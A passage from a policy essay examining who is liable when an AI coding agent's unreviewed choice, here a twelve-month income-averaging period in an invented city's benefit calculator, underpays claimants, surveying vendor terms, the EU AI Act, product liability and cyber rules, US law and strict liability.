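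Treude mainly objects that the terms treat delegating work to an agent like using a tool. A programmer who accepts a line from an autocomplete tool has seen the line and chosen it. An agent may make hundreds of choices before its user sees anything, yet the user is responsible for all of them. Anthropic's terms mention "Actions", such as manipulating software, but leave the risk of these with the user too. Treude thinks the arrangement made sense when the model was a sophisticated autocomplete, and leaves open whether it still does.

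The objection is right about the terms' assumption that users can check what they get. It is less clear that the outcome is wrong. An employer who delegates a job generally remains liable to outsiders for how the employee does it, even though the employer sees few of the employee's choices. The city likewise chose to use an agent and decided to release its work. But an employer can question or discipline an employee, while the city has little power over a vendor whose liability is capped at the price of a subscription.

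The people who have to follow the terms may also never see them. Treude points out that the tools rarely display these duties, and that developers may see the terms only when they open an account. At the city, a purchasing officer could have accepted the terms on behalf of an engineer who never learned that the vendor expected a review.

### Ordinary software and the EU's AI Act

Suppose the invented city were in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed, and on deployers, who use it. Most of the heavy duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of an AI system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long. Such a system is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler.

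The benefit calculator does a similar job, but the Act applies to it only if it is an AI system, and it probably isn't. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output. The Act's preamble excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". According to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), the Commission also excludes programs, such as spreadsheets, that carry out predefined calculations without learning, reasoning or modelling.

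Yet the agent chose the twelve months, so natural persons did not define all of the calculator's rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give some support for treating this as significant. The Commission considers how developers build a system as well as how it runs, and it counts deriving an algorithm from data as a form of inference. A lawyer for the claimants could argue that the agent derived the calculator's algorithm this way.

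Under the Act, the agent is probably an AI system and the calculator is something it made. The techniques the Commission lists, such as machine learning and expert systems, let the finished system itself learn or reason, and the calculator can do neither. But the line between AI systems and other software is unclear. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft guidelines for magnifying the Act's contradictions about human-defined rules. The final guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

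The calculator would very probably be high-risk if the agent had added a neural network to estimate earnings from bank statements and nobody reviewed the estimates before they determined payments. With plain arithmetic it falls outside the Act, although the same household could lose the same money. People can read and correct arithmetic but not a network's weights, which is a sensible reason to treat the two differently, though it doesn't help the claimant if nobody reads the arithmetic.

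### What a high-risk system must have

If the calculator did count as a high-risk AI system, Article 14 of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, would require the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers would have to be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 would require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

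Article 14 does not require anyone to review the code before release. Baum and colleagues note that rules like this rely on models of oversight developed for systems in which a person can step in at identifiable moments. With the calculator, a caseworker can step in before every payment, but has no reason to when they see only the figure of £312.50.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The city would probably have a record of each payment and the income figures behind it, which would help it find everyone it underpaid. The log would contain nothing about the agent's session, because it ended before the calculator made its first payment. Article 12 specifically requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match.

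Annex IV, which lists the contents of the provider's technical documentation, comes much closer to requiring design rationale. The provider must describe the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", along with any trade-offs and any outside tools it used in development. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. A provider who took this seriously would write something like the decision record for the averaging period.

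But the provider only has to explain the key choices, and nobody at the city knew that the averaging period was a choice. The provider could also have an agent write the rationale. The documentation is for regulators, so the claimant has no general right to read it. Article 86 instead entitles her to ask the city for a clear explanation of the main elements of its decision and the system's role in it.

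The duties on oversight, logging and documentation were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in service by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that launched an AI benefit calculator today and did not significantly change its design could therefore wait until then to comply.

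The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to the city as a user of the coding agent. The city previously had to ensure that its staff had enough "AI literacy", but now it has to take measures to support their literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course on how agents fill gaps in their instructions would probably satisfy the duty. Such a course might have made the engineer more suspicious of the passing tests, but the city would not break any rule if the engineer learned nothing from it.

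### Who pays for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to software whether or not it contains AI. The 1985 rules it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. Liability under the directive is strict, so injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* adds that the rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

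A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable, and a company that has a product made and sells it under its own name counts as a manufacturer. A company therefore can't avoid liability by pointing out that an agent wrote the code. EUbusiness reports that anyone who modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable. This could include a business that has an agent substantially rewrite the software in machines it resells. A manufacturer can't use a contract to take away an injured person's rights under these rules.

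Missing design records could affect a claim. Suppose a company sells a home heating controller with software written by an agent. One freezing night the controller turns off the heating, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. The tenant has a plausible claim but no access to the code. A court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, which might include the agent's log, the test results and any decision records.

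The court must presume that the controller was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the controller broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage. When technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

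A court can order a company to disclose only the records it has, so never keeping records is different from hiding them. Lawyers could argue about whether a missing log counts as a failure to disclose. A cynical company might prefer to have no log, in case it showed that the agent had raised a doubt and nobody had answered, but the company would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption. With records of successful tests in freezing weather, it could at least argue that something else burst the pipe. The directive thus gives companies a reason to keep design records, though mainly the ones they expect to help them in court.

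The underpaid claimants could make little use of the directive, even if the city had released the calculator after the deadline. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as £1,575 in missing benefit. If a claimant lost her home and became clinically depressed, her depression would count as damage, but she would still have to show that the underpayment caused it and that a wrong payment is a failure of safety. The city could also argue that the directive applies only to commercial activity and that paying housing benefit is not commercial.

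She can recover the arrears without the directive. The benefit regulations entitle her to the correct amount, so she can appeal using her payslips and the three-month rule, and nobody has to prove that the program was defective.

### Security duties and a withdrawn proposal

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on makers of software and connected devices that apply even if no one has been harmed. A manufacturer must assess security risks, document how it dealt with them, keep a list of software components and repair vulnerabilities for a support period that is usually at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, it has also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

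These duties are the same whether people or agents wrote the code. A manufacturer must therefore be able to repair, perhaps years later, a program none of its employees wrote. That is a good reason to keep someone who understands the program, although the manufacturer could also rely on another agent. The Act would not have helped the claimants, because a wrong averaging period is not a security flaw, and because the city built the calculator for its own use and did not put it on the market.

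The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people with financial losses. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

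People with such losses now depend on national law, which usually requires them to prove who was careless and how the carelessness caused the harm. Without the proposed presumption, gaps in a defendant's records can hurt the claimant more than the defendant.

### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on liability for software. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed. Even where software counts as a product, state law usually bars product liability claims for purely financial losses.

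Recent federal measures for the largest AI companies are mainly voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Such audits may improve the agents, but the commitments concern the companies' own controls and don't make anyone responsible for checking a program that a customer builds with an agent.

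American benefit claimants have had some success with constitutional law. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. The case did not involve an AI agent, but it gave the claimants an examination of how the state had calculated their budgets, which a payment alone would not have given them.

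### Can strict liability close the gap?

Strict liability, which makes an organisation pay for harm whether or not it was careless, has advantages when nobody seems to be at fault. The victim isn't left with the loss, and a court doesn't have to find a culprit who may not exist. This also makes it less tempting to blame the engineer for a manager's decision. The organisation has a reason to prevent harm, and its insurer may refuse to cover software that nobody has checked, so strict liability can indirectly lead to better understanding of the software.

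The strength of that incentive depends on how many victims claim. Suppose the calculator had a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cost 400 people a total of £630,000, and a £10,000 check would reliably find it. If every victim claimed, releasing the calculator unchecked would have an expected cost to the city of £31,500, so the check would be worth buying. If only 60 noticed the error and claimed, the expected cost would fall to £4,725, and a manager who considered only the city's budget would skip the check. People who trust an official letter are unlikely to recalculate their own benefit, so many may never claim.

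Strict liability would fill only the gap in compensation, even if every victim were paid in full. Claimants may care most about that gap, but any gap in culpability would remain, and victims would not be guaranteed an explanation. A court can presume a defect and award damages without anyone finding the faulty line of code, and a company may settle early to avoid an inquiry. In either case, the victim may be paid without learning whether the fault remains.

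The law can also require explanations directly. Public bodies must often give reasons for their decisions. When a computer alone makes a decision with legal effects, EU data protection law lets the person affected ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. This right doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition, so it could cover ordinary software such as the calculator.

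If the city had told the claimant that it averaged her income over twelve months, an adviser who knew the regulations could have spotted the error. That would have helped her more than most of the liability rules. But an official could find the averaging period in the code and report it accurately without being able to justify it, or even knowing that an agent had chosen it.

The city can ask for more in its own contracts. It could require the vendor to keep each session's log for several years, identify the exact model, and provide someone to explain the agent's behaviour after a serious fault. A vendor that would refuse one small city might agree if many cities bought its services together. The vendor still couldn't explain why a twelve-month average was right for people who had just lost work. The city would have to make explaining that choice part of the policy lead's job and pay for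 the time it takes.
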